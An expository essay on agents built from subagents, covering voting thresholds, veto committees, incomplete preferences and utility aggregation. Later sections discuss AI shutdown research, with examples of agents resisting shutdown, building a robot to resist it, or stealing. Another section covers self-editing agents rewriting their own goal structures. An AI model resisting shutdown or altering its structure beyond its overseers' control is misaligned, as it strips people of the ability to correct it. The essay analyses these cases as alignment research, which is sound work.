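A stricter voting rule can prevent cycles without restricting the proposals. Suppose n parts vote on a cycle of m options, and each step needs at least q votes. A part with a consistent ranking can support at most m − 1 of the m steps, because supporting every step would make its own preferences circular. The parts can therefore cast at most (m − 1)n votes in favour, but the cycle needs at least mq, so no cycle is possible if q is greater than (m − 1)n/m.

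In the free-afternoon example, the agent has three parts and three options, so the parts can cast at most six votes for the steps of the cycle. That is just enough to give each of the three steps two votes, so a rule requiring more than two votes per step would end the cycle. To rule out cycles among ten options, the rule would have to require more than 90% of the votes, and this threshold approaches unanimity as the number of options grows.

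When the options are points in a space, the required majority can depend on the number of dimensions instead of the number of options. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that some option is unbeaten if every change needs the support of more than d/(d + 1) of the voters, where d is the number of dimensions. The theorem assumes that the space is bounded, includes its edges and has no gaps or dents. It also assumes that the voters' preferences are continuous and that no voter finds a compromise between two options worse than both.

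| Dimensions | Share that must agree | Votes needed from 5 parts | Votes needed from 99 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1/2 | 3 | 50 |
| 2 | more than 2/3 | 4 | 67 |
| 3 | more than 3/4 | 4 | 75 |
| 4 | more than 4/5 | 5 | 80 |
| 10 | more than 10/11 | 5 | 91 |

For three parts planning work and football, Greenberg's threshold requires all three to agree. A small set of parts that decides many issues will usually need unanimity too. The theorem guarantees only that some option is unbeaten, so votes may still cycle among the other options.

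Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed that, under their assumptions, no proposal can win more than 1 − 1/e of the votes, or about 63.2%, against the average of all the ideal points. A 64% threshold therefore keeps that average stable however many dimensions there are. For ideal points spread evenly over the triangle in the example, the average is (1.33, 1), and no line through it leaves more than five-ninths of the triangle on one side.

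The result requires very many voters whose preferences behave much like distances. Their ideal points must also have a log-concave distribution, meaning the logarithm of the density never dips below the straight line between any two points on its graph. A bell curve meets this condition, but a distribution split into separate camps doesn't. If 999 parts split equally among the triangle's three corners, any two camps have two-thirds of the votes, which is enough to pass a proposal under a 64% rule. The theorem is therefore little help for a mind with a few strong drives, though it might apply to a system with thousands of parts whose preferences vary gradually.

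Higher thresholds also make an agent's goal depend more on its history. Suppose five parts of a person want one, two, three, four and five hours of work a day. Under simple majority rule, the person always settles at three hours. If a change needs four votes out of five, the person stays at whatever amount they started with, as long as it is from two to four hours. If every part then wants half an hour less, a person working three hours would cut down to two and a half under majority rule but stay at three under the stricter rule. The stricter rule makes the goal more stable but less responsive to what the parts want.

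### Putting one part in charge

A hierarchy of subsystems can prevent preference cycles. Suppose the fatigue subsystem decides whenever it prefers one plan to another, ambition decides when fatigue is indifferent, and boredom decides when both are indifferent. The agent then has a complete and transitive ranking of plans.

But the lower parts rarely matter. Ambition can choose only among plans that are exactly the same distance from (0, 0). Among plans two units away, for example, it would choose (2, 0). Otherwise, the slightest gain for fatigue outweighs any loss to ambition or boredom.

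The hierarchy rules out cycles only if the top part, here fatigue, decides even when it has very little at stake. Suppose the person can do no extra work, 40 extra minutes or 80, and fatigue leaves differences of less than an hour to ambition. Ambition then chooses 40 minutes over none and 80 over 40. But 80 minutes and none differ by more than an hour, so fatigue chooses none over 80, which completes a cycle.

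An agent run by fatigue ends up at (0, 0), as does one that decides work and football separately by majority. An observer could tell them apart by changing fatigue's preferences. If fatigue came to prefer two hours less of each activity, the agent it runs would move to (−2, −2), while the agent that votes on each activity would stay at (0, 0), which is still the median for both. The hierarchy therefore keeps the agent's choices coherent but makes its goal only as stable as the preferences of one part. An outsider could also change the goal by influencing only that part.

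If each part has full control of a different matter, no single part rules the agent, but the outcome can be bad for all the parts. In Kavka's internal prisoner's dilemma, for example, the routine of late nights and late mornings is stable, although both parts would prefer a different one.

### Fighting over the rules

Riker objects that the parts may also disagree about the rules. If they know which outcome each rule leads to, they will prefer the rules that lead to the outcomes they want. The parts that lose under one rule then have a reason to replace it. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) calls institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". Fiorina and Shepsle add that losers can also introduce new options, redefine the issues, move the decision elsewhere or leave the group.

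In the planned week, instability can move from the choice of a plan to the choice of how to divide the issues. One division led to (1.5, 1.5). Turning the axes again so that one points towards three hours of football for each hour of work gives (0.4, 1.2), and pointing it towards three hours of work for each hour of football gives (0.9, 0.3). If the parts choose among these three divisions by majority, knowing where each one leads, their preferences form a cycle in which each division loses to another.

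| Resulting plan | Distance from fatigue's ideal | From ambition's | From boredom's | Who prefers it to the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 2.92 | 2.12 | |
| (0.4, 1.2) | 1.26 | 3.79 | 1.84 | fatigue and boredom |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | 3.11 | 2.85 | fatigue and ambition |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 2.92 | 2.12 | ambition and boredom |

Feld and Grofman report that the possible outcomes always contain such cycles when there are three voters, and they suspect the same is true of larger groups.

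Riker's objection also applies to rules that protect other rules. A group that governs itself can't bind itself to its own rules, because the same group decides whether to enforce them. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle, 2016) gives examples from Congress. The United States Senate required a two-thirds vote to end debate on a change to its own rules, but in 1975 a majority of senators backed the presiding officer in proceeding without one. That dispute ended with a lower threshold for closing most debates. In 1890 members of the House of Representatives tried to block business by staying silent during roll calls, so that too few members would count as present. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, counted them as present anyway, and the House changed its rules to allow this about two weeks later.

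Rules can still last if nobody who can change them wants to. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, compares this to children playing baseball, where the child who brought the bat and ball can insist on different rules by threatening to go home. Similarly, a person's plan that always overrode fatigue would fail once the person fell asleep.

Shepsle replies to Riker that changing rules is usually much harder than changing decisions. In McKelvey's model, people can make proposals without risk, but someone who tries and fails to change an institution may face punishment. The change also often needs more than a simple majority. Often the new rules must also beat the old ones in a final choice, so reformers can't lead the group through a long series of changes.

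Uncertainty also makes people more cautious about changing their internal rules. Suppose a new rule would certainly make fatigue better off by one unit. It would also make either ambition or boredom better off by one unit and the other worse off by two, but neither part knows which of them would gain. Each expects to lose half a unit, so both vote against the rule and it fails, even though two of the three parts would have been better off under it.

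Shepsle adds that groups often make an exception to a rule instead of changing it, much as a police officer may ignore a driver going slightly over the speed limit. A dieter may likewise eat cake on a birthday without giving up the diet. Small exceptions can help a rule survive because they give people who dislike it less reason to replace it.

These replies make it plausible that rules change less often than decisions, but they don't show that any set of rules is permanent. Shepsle calls an institution renegotiation-proof if no group with the power to change it would want to under any circumstances. He doubts that any institution meets this standard.

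Riker's objection also assumes that the parts can predict what different rules would lead to and have some way of changing the rules. Hunger can influence what a person eats without evaluating how the person makes decisions. An agent made of such simple parts may keep its internal rules because none of the parts can challenge them. A part that plans ahead is more likely to challenge them.

### When the agent can rewrite its own structure

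Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's connections to improve its performance on a task. If the network contains subagents, training can change their preferences, the rules that combine them, or both. The subagents don't vote on these changes. If they can't influence training, they can't fight over the rules in the way Riker described, and their structure lasts until the people in charge change it.

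The agent's goal may still change in the next round of training. In the planned week, dividing the issues differently moved the outcome from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) while every part's preferences stayed the same. An engineer who checked only those preferences would miss the change.

The rules can also gradually change the parts. Greif and Laitin propose the term "quasi-parameters" for conditions that are fixed in the short run but that an institution can slowly alter. Economists often treat all of an institution's surroundings as fixed. Suppose a person lets ambition decide how to spend every evening. Boredom may weaken as the person loses interest in football, which would reinforce the arrangement, or fatigue may grow until the arrangement collapses. A network that helps to produce or grade its own training examples could change its parts in a similar way.

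An agent that can edit itself directly may have little of the protection that Shepsle described. It could try a new rule on a copy of itself and delete the copy if the results were bad, so a failed attempt would do little harm. In the example with the new rule, a trial would also remove the uncertainty about whether ambition or boredom gains, and the one that gains would join fatigue in adopting the rule. Such an agent is closer to McKelvey's model than to the Senate, and its parts could go through the cycle in the table repeatedly, changing the agent's goal each time.

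Requiring a large majority for changes to the structure would help only if the parts couldn't ignore or reinterpret that requirement. Something outside their control may have to enforce it, such as hardware they can't alter or an engineer with sole permission to make changes. Either could keep the structure stable, but the engineer would also gain power over the agent's goal, because whoever divides the issues influences where the agent settles.

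The agent could also delay every rule change. If a new rule took effect only after a year, the parts might not be able to predict which future disputes it would help them win, so they would have less reason to fight over it. Repeals would need the same delay. Otherwise, the parts that did worse under the new rule could try to restore the old one as soon as they found out.

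## What happens if every part has a veto?

As the number of options grows, the majority needed to rule out cycles approaches unanimity. *Why Subagents?* assumes unanimity, so every subagent must consent before the agent gives up what it has. In 2019 Wentworth argued that such a committee is a better general model of a consistent agent than a single utility function. In 2023 he and David Lorell argued that a sensible committee would bargain away its vetoes.

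### Why vetoes prevent cycles

Suppose an agent makes a change only if it leaves at least one subagent better off and none worse off. If a series of such changes led back to the starting point, some subagent would have to rank the end above the start even though they are the same, which a consistent ranking rules out. So the agent's choices never form a cycle, and nobody can use it as a money pump.

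The drawback is that the agent leaves some pairs of options unranked, as Wentworth's diner does with pepperoni alone and mushroom alone. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, use small improvements to distinguish this lack of ranking from indifference. Someone who can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche may have no preference. If they then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, saving their father looks slightly better than before, but the choice still isn't settled. It would be if the two options had been exactly equal. In the same way, a free drink with the pepperoni pizza needn't persuade the subagent that wants mushrooms.

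Every committee of this kind has acyclic preferences and, conversely, if there are finitely many options, any acyclic preferences are those of some committee with vetoes. The construction starts with everything the agent prefers, including what follows by transitivity. For each unranked pair x and y, these preferences can be completed into one full ranking with x above y and another with y above x. Each ranking is given to a subagent. All the subagents share the agent's preferences, and for every other pair at least two of them disagree, so the committee accepts exactly the changes that the agent would.

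The smallest number of subagents that can do this is the order dimension of the preferences. Each subagent is an axis, and an option's position along the axis is its utility for that subagent. For the diner, plain cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1). The diner accepts a move that goes up on at least one axis and down on none. A single axis would have to put pepperoni above mushroom, below it or level with it, and none of these describes a diner who keeps whichever they have, so the order dimension is two. With a third optional topping, there would be eight pizzas and the order dimension would be three.

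This number is the minimum needed to reproduce the choices, and the agent may have more parts or none. For example, two subagents with exactly opposite rankings would keep the person with the free afternoon in their starting state, as the three vetoes for fatigue, ambition and boredom did. Wentworth would bet that an AI reading a person's values from a complete brain scan would find several optimisers negotiating. The construction doesn't support that bet, because it produces a committee for any acyclic preferences, whatever mechanism produces them.

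### A market's hidden state

Wentworth's main example of a committee with vetoes is a financial market. Traders exchange goods only when neither side objects, and markets are famously hard to exploit. Yet a market generally has no utility function, because its holdings depend on which traders are rich.

Suppose two traders each have $100 and deal with the outside world at fixed prices. One always invests in oil and the other always in wheat. They bet $50 on an election. Depending on who wins, the pair ends up with $150 of oil and $50 of wheat, or the other way round. The bet changes the distribution of wealth between them, and this won't reverse by itself because the winner would veto returning the money. An observer who sees only prices and purchases would think the pair's tastes had changed, since the prices are the same in both cases.

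Wentworth handles path-dependent preferences, which depend on the route an agent took, by splitting states. If someone prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia, then "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" count as two states. The person can't move directly from one to the other, so they have no preference between them. Because this method always works, a theorist could also use it to explain away a real cycle by declaring that the person who pays to return to New York arrives in a new state each time. The model makes testable predictions only if the theorist specifies the hidden state in advance, as one can with the traders' bank balances.

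### The deal that vetoes prevent

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argued that a committee with vetoes can avoid every money pump and still waste opportunities. A diner with two subagents, taste and health, illustrates the argument. The numbers are the subagents' utilities.

| Pizza | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 1 |

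Both subagents prefer pepperoni to anchovy, but health ranks mushroom first and taste ranks it last. Suppose the diner has an even chance of getting a mushroom pizza with an offer to swap it for pepperoni, or an anchovy pizza with an offer to swap it for mushroom. Health vetoes the swap from mushroom to pepperoni, and taste vetoes the swap from anchovy to mushroom. The diner therefore eats mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time.

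If both subagents gave up their vetoes before knowing which pizza would come, the diner would still eat mushroom half the time, but would eat pepperoni instead of anchovy the other half. Taste's expected utility would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 and health's from 1.5 to 2.

If the two offers aren't equally likely, the contract can use a lottery. Suppose the diner has mushroom and can swap it for pepperoni 60% of the time, and has anchovy and can swap it for mushroom 20% of the time. The subagents could agree to accept every swap from anchovy to mushroom but only a random third of the swaps from mushroom to pepperoni. The diner then gains and loses mushroom equally often, so the contract replaces a 20% chance of anchovy with a 20% chance of pepperoni. Each subagent prefers pepperoni to anchovy, which is enough for both to approve the contract without comparing the strength of the taste and health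 preferences.

The contract also completes the diner's preferences. With equally likely offers, the diner now ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy third. With the lottery, the diner acts as if mushroom and pepperoni were equally good and better than anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that a committee with incomplete preferences has a reason to make them more complete, because the change leaves it better off by its original standards.

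The argument requires three options, where the agent prefers one to another but can't rank the third against either. The four pizzas in the 2019 essay include no such trio. But adding a free drink could create one, if the subagent that wants mushrooms would still refuse pepperoni with the drink.

The subagents must also agree on how likely each offer is. Suppose taste considers the two offers equally likely, while health thinks the mushroom pizza will be offered nine times out of ten. Health would then sign only if, when an offer came up, it gave way at most a sixth as often as taste did. Taste would insist that health give way at least a third as often, so no version of the contract would satisfy both.

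Even if the subagents sign the contract, something has to enforce it. Once the mushroom pizza arrives, health loses two units by keeping its promise, so it has a reason to break that promise, just as ambition did after its late Monday. An engineer could write the contract into a machine's code, but a person has no obvious equivalent. If the subagents already know which pizza has come, one of them has nothing to gain from signing.

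The subagents also have to agree on the contract's terms. In the case with equal odds, health would prefer a contract in which taste always gives way and health gives way only slightly more than a third of the time. Taste would prefer one in which health always gives way and taste gives way only slightly more than two-thirds of the time. Either contract is better than none, but if each subagent holds out for its favourite, they get no contract. The argument therefore shows that the subagents could gain by giving up their vetoes, but not that they will give them up.

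### Planning ahead without a complete ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the waste comes from a short-sighted rule for using vetoes, not from incomplete preferences themselves. Under that rule, the agent compares its current option only with the next one, and switches only if it prefers the next one. Suppose the diner has an anchovy pizza and knows they can swap it for mushroom, then swap the mushroom for pepperoni. Taste vetoes the first swap, so the diner is stuck with anchovy, although both subagents prefer pepperoni. A diner who compared whole plans would make the first swap in order to reach pepperoni.

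But allowing every swap between unranked options would also be dangerous. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that may take any option that isn't worse than the alternative. A diner like this could swap mushroom for anchovy, pay ten cents to swap anchovy for pepperoni, and then swap pepperoni for mushroom. The diner would have mushroom again but ten cents less, and could repeat the cycle.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule that avoids both problems. At each step, the agent picks a plan that it doesn't rank below any other plan still open to it. It also rules out any plan that was worse than another plan available at an earlier step. The diner with the anchovy pizza therefore ends up with mushroom or pepperoni. The diner who begins with mushroom never pays to get it back, because keeping it for free was better. The rule only narrows the choice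 among acceptable plans, so the agent never has to act against its preferences.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids all foreseeable sure losses and never passes up a foreseeable sure gain. The proof allows incomplete preferences, but no chain of preferences that includes a strict one may lead back to the option it started from. The result also covers uncertain events, though if the agent makes a new plan at each step, the chance of each event must not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice doesn't need this condition.

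### Is the planner's ranking complete after all?

Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences. If so, the rule completes the agent's preferences immediately instead of gradually. Petersen replied that several plans were acceptable at the start. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred that option all along.

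The diner's two equally likely offers show how far each of them is right. There are four ways to respond without a lottery.

| Mushroom to pepperoni? | Anchovy to mushroom? | Taste expects | Health expects | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuse | 0.5 | 1.5 | none |
| accept | refuse | 2 | 0.5 | pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| refuse | accept | 0 | 3 | mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy |
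| accept | accept | 1.5 | 2 | pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |

Petersen's rule excludes only the first policy, which is worse for both subagents than the last. The first policy is also the only one that fits no ranking, because it keeps anchovy rather than switching to mushroom, and mushroom rather than switching to pepperoni, although both subagents prefer pepperoni to anchovy. So in this example Wentworth is right that avoiding waste makes the diner's choices within one plan look like those of an agent with a single ranking, but Petersen is right that the diner's preferences don't determine which ranking. The diner could follow a different one tomorrow, so their choices can be coherent within each plan without revealing a stable goal.

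Philosophers disagree about whether the first policy is irrational for an agent whose gaps don't come from subagents. Bales and colleagues hold that an action is permissible if, however things turn out, its result is no worse than any alternative's. Keeping both vetoes passes this test, because the diner ranks mushroom neither above nor below the other two. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Francis and Gustafsson argue that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. By that standard the diner must prefer giving up both vetoes, since this turns a half chance of anchovy into a half chance of pepperoni. The dispute makes no difference for a committee whose subagents maximise expected utility, because both would vote to give up the vetoes.

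Unexpected offers can also close some gaps. Suppose the diner turns down pepperoni for mushroom, and the waiter then unexpectedly offers to swap the mushroom for anchovy. The diner can't rank mushroom against anchovy, but anchovy is worse than the pepperoni they gave up. Under an extended version of Petersen's rule, the diner must refuse, so they act as if they preferred mushroom to anchovy.

Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. The proof applies when preferences are transitive and the options can be sorted into groups, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. In that case, the agent can still choose among at least as many options as there are groups, whatever new offers arrive. The diner has two groups, one with pepperoni and anchovy and one with only mushroom, so the choice between pepperoni and mushroom, the best in each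 group, stays open.

The 2019 essay is right that vetoes prevent cycles and that a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. But its suggestion that such a committee wastes nothing is wrong, because vetoes can block deals that would help every part. The 2023 argument doesn't show that a capable agent must end up with complete preferences, since an agent that plans ahead can keep many of the gaps in its preferences.

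### Gaps that let people switch off a machine

Incomplete preferences matter to AI safety because a machine that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers to stop has a reason to switch itself off. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley looked for preferences that would keep a machine both useful and willing to let people shut it down. Exact indifference would be fragile, because any small advantage of staying on would make the machine prefer to stay on. A gap in its preferences can survive small advantages, as it did for the child choosing between two parents.

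Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. In practice, every action leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown, and Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything to change those chances. This counters the worry that the agent would resist shutdown at random.

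We can picture this agent as a committee with one subagent for each possible shutdown time. Each subagent considers only what will happen if shutdown comes at its time. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can either allow shutdown or give up a paperclip to make early shutdown less likely.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
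| Chance that it comes late | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but both subagents vote to allow it because resisting would leave each with one fewer paperclip. Neither subagent cares how likely its own case is, so neither gains from changing that probability.

Vetoes alone would make this agent indecisive. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The subagent for early shutdown prefers the $1, and the one for late shutdown prefers to wait. Thornley therefore adds conditions under which the agent sums their utilities. Taking the $1 gives each subagent 1, for a total of 2. Waiting gives the first subagent 0 and the second 3, for a total of 3, so the agent waits. The agent's preferences among the options it meets once deployed are then complete, and the gaps matter mainly during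 training. This answers much of Wentworth's worry about completion, because the completed ranking still ignores how likely each shutdown time is.

Early experiments support part of the proposal. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models with a reward that shrank each time a model repeated a previous choice of how long to run. They then tested the models on 500 new problems in which influencing the time of shutdown raised the expected score overall but lowered the expected score for each possible shutdown time. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. Neither model had seen such problems in training, so the training generalised. Still, the proposal requires a probability of zero, and the second model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so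 was better whichever time shutdown came.

Ignoring the odds of shutdown has drawbacks. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Theft raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and early shutdown forfeits a further $100. The agent steals because theft gets it a dollar more no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. Thorstad (2026) objects more generally in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that running longer is often worthwhile because it lets an agent do more good. In a game where pressing a button gives the agent time to collect more coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins are at stake.

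Thorstad also doubts that the problem requires this remedy, because an agent that cares about human preferences would treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing could do harm. This is a fair objection to theorems that leave such requests out. It is less reassuring about an agent whose training has failed to make it care, which is the case Thornley's proposal is meant to address.

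*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes the shutdown request in its model, where each option pairs a task with a decision to shut down or not. One of these pairs is the status quo, and the machine tries to satisfy the human's preferences. The model requires preferences about tasks to be independent of preferences about shutdown. This requirement seems to fit a routine shutdown at the end of the day better than an emergency, when someone wants the machine off because of what it is doing.

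Commitments made in advance cause trouble for Thornley's agent, as they did for the diner's vetoes. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent's last step earns nothing or $3, and if it earns $3, people will probably shut the agent down before that step. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the $3 is available. If shutdown comes late, the robot raises the agent's expected earnings from $2.50 to $3.33. If shutdown comes early, the robot changes nothing, so the agent builds it if doing so is free. After the toss, the agent would no longer gain by resisting. Thornley expects the cost of such commitments to deter the agent in most cases.

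## Can the parts merge into one weighted goal?

If the diner's two subagents, taste and health, give up their vetoes, they need another way to settle conflicts. One option is to multiply each subagent's utility by a weight, add the results and choose the pizza with the highest total. With equal weights, pepperoni scores 4, mushroom 3 and anchovy 1. Mushroom ranks first if taste's weight falls below two-thirds of health's, and anchovy outscores mushroom if taste's weight rises above three times health's.

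These three rankings match the diner's three policies that wasted nothing. No weights match the policy in which both subagents keep their vetoes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that, for any agent that can also use a lottery to choose between policies, a policy is Pareto optimal (no other policy is better for every part) exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities. A committee that wastes nothing therefore acts as if its parts had merged their goals, even if nothing inside it computes the sum.

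### Adding up strengths of desire

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, wanted to know how to judge what is good for a society, but the theorem applies to any whole with parts. It assumes that each part ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the agent as a whole does so too. It also assumes that if every part is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. It follows that the agent's utility function is

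U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the parts' utility functions, a₁ to aₙ are their weights, and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

These assumptions allow negative weights, so the agent could count a part's satisfaction against an outcome. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato lists stronger conditions that prevent this. The weights can all be zero or positive if the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every part does. They can all be positive if the agent also strictly prefers the first lottery whenever every part finds it at least as good and at least one part strictly prefers it.

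The theorem needs utilities that measure how strongly a part prefers one option to another, and these can be derived from preferences over gambles. Suppose fatigue is indifferent between an afternoon of work and a gamble with a 30% chance of rest and a 70% chance of football. If its utility is 1 for rest and 0 for football, its utility for work must be 0.3. The table gives utilities of this kind for ambition and boredom. The three rankings are the same ones that formed a cycle under majority rule.

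| | Rest | Work | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ambition | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Boredom | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Total if ambition counts double | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The totals are ordinary numbers, so ranking the options by total can't produce a cycle. With equal weights, the person rests. Two of the three parts still rank football above rest, but switching to football would lower fatigue's score by 1 and raise the other two scores by only 0.9 combined. If ambition counts double, the person works.

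*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an intuitive proof that such general assumptions lead to addition, and the proof also works for two parts of a person. Suppose fatigue cares only about getting a nap and ambition only about finishing a chapter. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads brings both the nap and the chapter, and tails brings neither. In the other, heads brings only the nap and tails only the chapter. Each part has an even chance of getting what it wants in either toss, so both parts are indifferent between the tosses, and the agent must be too.

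Because the agent maximises expected utility, it must value the nap and the chapter together at the sum of their separate values, if getting neither counts as zero. When only the nap is at stake, the agent must rank gambles as fatigue does, so its utility is fatigue's utility multiplied by a fixed number, which is fatigue's weight.

The theorem assumes that the agent already ranks all lotteries consistently, so it doesn't explain how an agent becomes coherent. It doesn't apply to a person whose parts decide by majority vote and end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But if an agent is coherent and respects its parts' unanimous preferences, its choices must fit some set of weights on the parts' goals.

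### Who sets the weights?

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the weights from the whole's ranking. Suppose the person finds the nap alone just as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of both the nap and the chapter and a 60% chance of neither. Fatigue's weight is then 0.4 and ambition's is 0.6. An observer can measure the weights this way if each part cares about something that the others are indifferent to. But an engineer who hasn't decided how an agent should choose can't get the weights from the theorem.

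Even measured weights don't show which part has the stronger preference. If we doubled all of fatigue's utilities and halved its weight, every choice would stay the same. Philosophers disagree about what this means for comparisons between people. John Broome held that Harsanyi's theorem presupposes such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey held that it lets us derive them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it does neither. Harsanyi himself thought a rational person must act as if the comparisons made sense. Acting as if they do may be enough for a composite agent, since coherence requires only a fixed rate of exchange between the parts.

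Among people, a principle of impartiality can help set the rate. It treats two outcomes as equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But this requires levels that we can compare, and it isn't obvious that a craving deserves impartial treatment.

According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), the economist Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's theorems had little relevance to social ethics. One of Sen's objections was that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Suppose an agent has two parts that dislike risk, so that each part's utility is the square root of its well-being. Giving each part five units of well-being produces a total utility of about 4.5, while giving one part ten and the other none produces about 3.2. An agent that adds utilities therefore prefers the equal split, but one that adds well-being directly ranks the two outcomes equally. The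 parts' caution about gambles thus affects how the agent divides well-being between them even when nothing is uncertain.

The scale also matters if each part supplies its own numbers, because a part that multiplied its utilities by ten would have ten times the influence. An obvious remedy is to give every part's best option a 1 and its worst a 0, as in the table. But each part's influence then depends on which options are available. Suppose we add a marathon, and fatigue's utility drops as much from football to the marathon as it does from rest to football. On the new scale, fatigue gives rest 1, work 0.65, football 0.5 and the marathon 0. If ambition gives the marathon 0.2 and boredom gives it 0.3, their other numbers don't change.

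The totals are now 1.6 for rest, 1.65 for work, 2 for football and 0.5 for the marathon. Adding the marathon, which came last, makes the person play football instead of resting. Someone who controls the menu can steer such an agent by adding an option that one part hates, even though the agent's ranking of each menu contains no cycle. Fixing the scales in advance, whatever is on the menu, would prevent this.

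### Weights that follow forecasts

Harsanyi's theorem uses the same probabilities for every part. Critch studies two parties who build a machine to act for both, and who disagree even though each knows what the other believes. He proves that a Pareto optimal machine must calculate each party's expected utility from that party's own beliefs. After each observation, the machine must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the observation.

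Suppose ambition and boredom start with equal weights, and ambition assigns rain a probability of 0.8 while boredom assigns it 0.2. If it rains, their weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 to 1. If they repeat these forecasts every day, a second wet day changes the ratio to 16 to 1, while a dry day returns it to 1 to 1. If it rains on 30 of the first 50 days, the ratio reaches 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Ambition then determines almost every decision, although neither part's goals have changed and ambition's forecast of 0.8 was well above the observed rate of 0.6.

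The parts may still accept this arrangement because it works like a bet. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27. Splitting the cake would give each only 20.

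No robot with fixed weights can carry out this bet. Whatever the colour, it would give Alice the whole cake if she had more than two-thirds of the weight, give it all to Bob if she had less than a third, and cut it in half if her weight was in between. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, every observation would multiply their weights by the same number, so the ratio would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

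It is less clear that an engineer should want such an agent. Whatever the true chance of red, Alice's and Bob's expected utilities add up to 30 under the bet and 40 if they split the cake. They both like the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. Critch's result also assumes that they still disagree after learning each other's beliefs. If boredom knew that ambition had seen a weather report, it would do better to change its forecast than to bet.

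Someone who knows the starting weights and the forecasts can predict how each observation will change the agent's priorities, but an onlooker who sees only the choices might conclude that the person no longer cares about football. Critch suggests that such a shift could feel to the agent like finding the answer to a moral question. The agent acts as if one hidden fact determined both how the world works and whose values are correct.

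The shifting weights also make the agent easier to manipulate, because anyone who controls what it observes can change which part it favours. For example, a seller of football tickets could do this with false weather reports. The parts that lose the bet have a reason to back out, so the agreement needs enforcement, just as the contract that replaced the diner's vetoes did. Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee a deal both parties would sign, because a machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be Pareto optimal.

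### When the parts are predictions

The logarithmic pooling that Lee and colleagues use to combine subagents also takes a weighted sum, but of the logarithms of probabilities, which gives a weighted geometric mean of the subagents' distributions. The paper defines a subagent's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the subagent assigned to that outcome, which statisticians call the log score. A subagent gains from joining the group if its expected log score is higher when outcomes are drawn from the combined distribution than from its own.

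With only two outcomes, if one of two different subagents gains from combining, the other loses. Suppose one gives rest a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, with work as the only alternative. At equal weights, the combined probability of rest is 0.79. Both favour rest, so the first gains because rest becomes more likely than it would be under the first alone, and the second loses because rest becomes less likely than under the second alone. If the first had given rest only 0.4, the combined probability would be 0.71 and both would lose, because work would be less likely than the first prefers and rest less likely than the second prefers.

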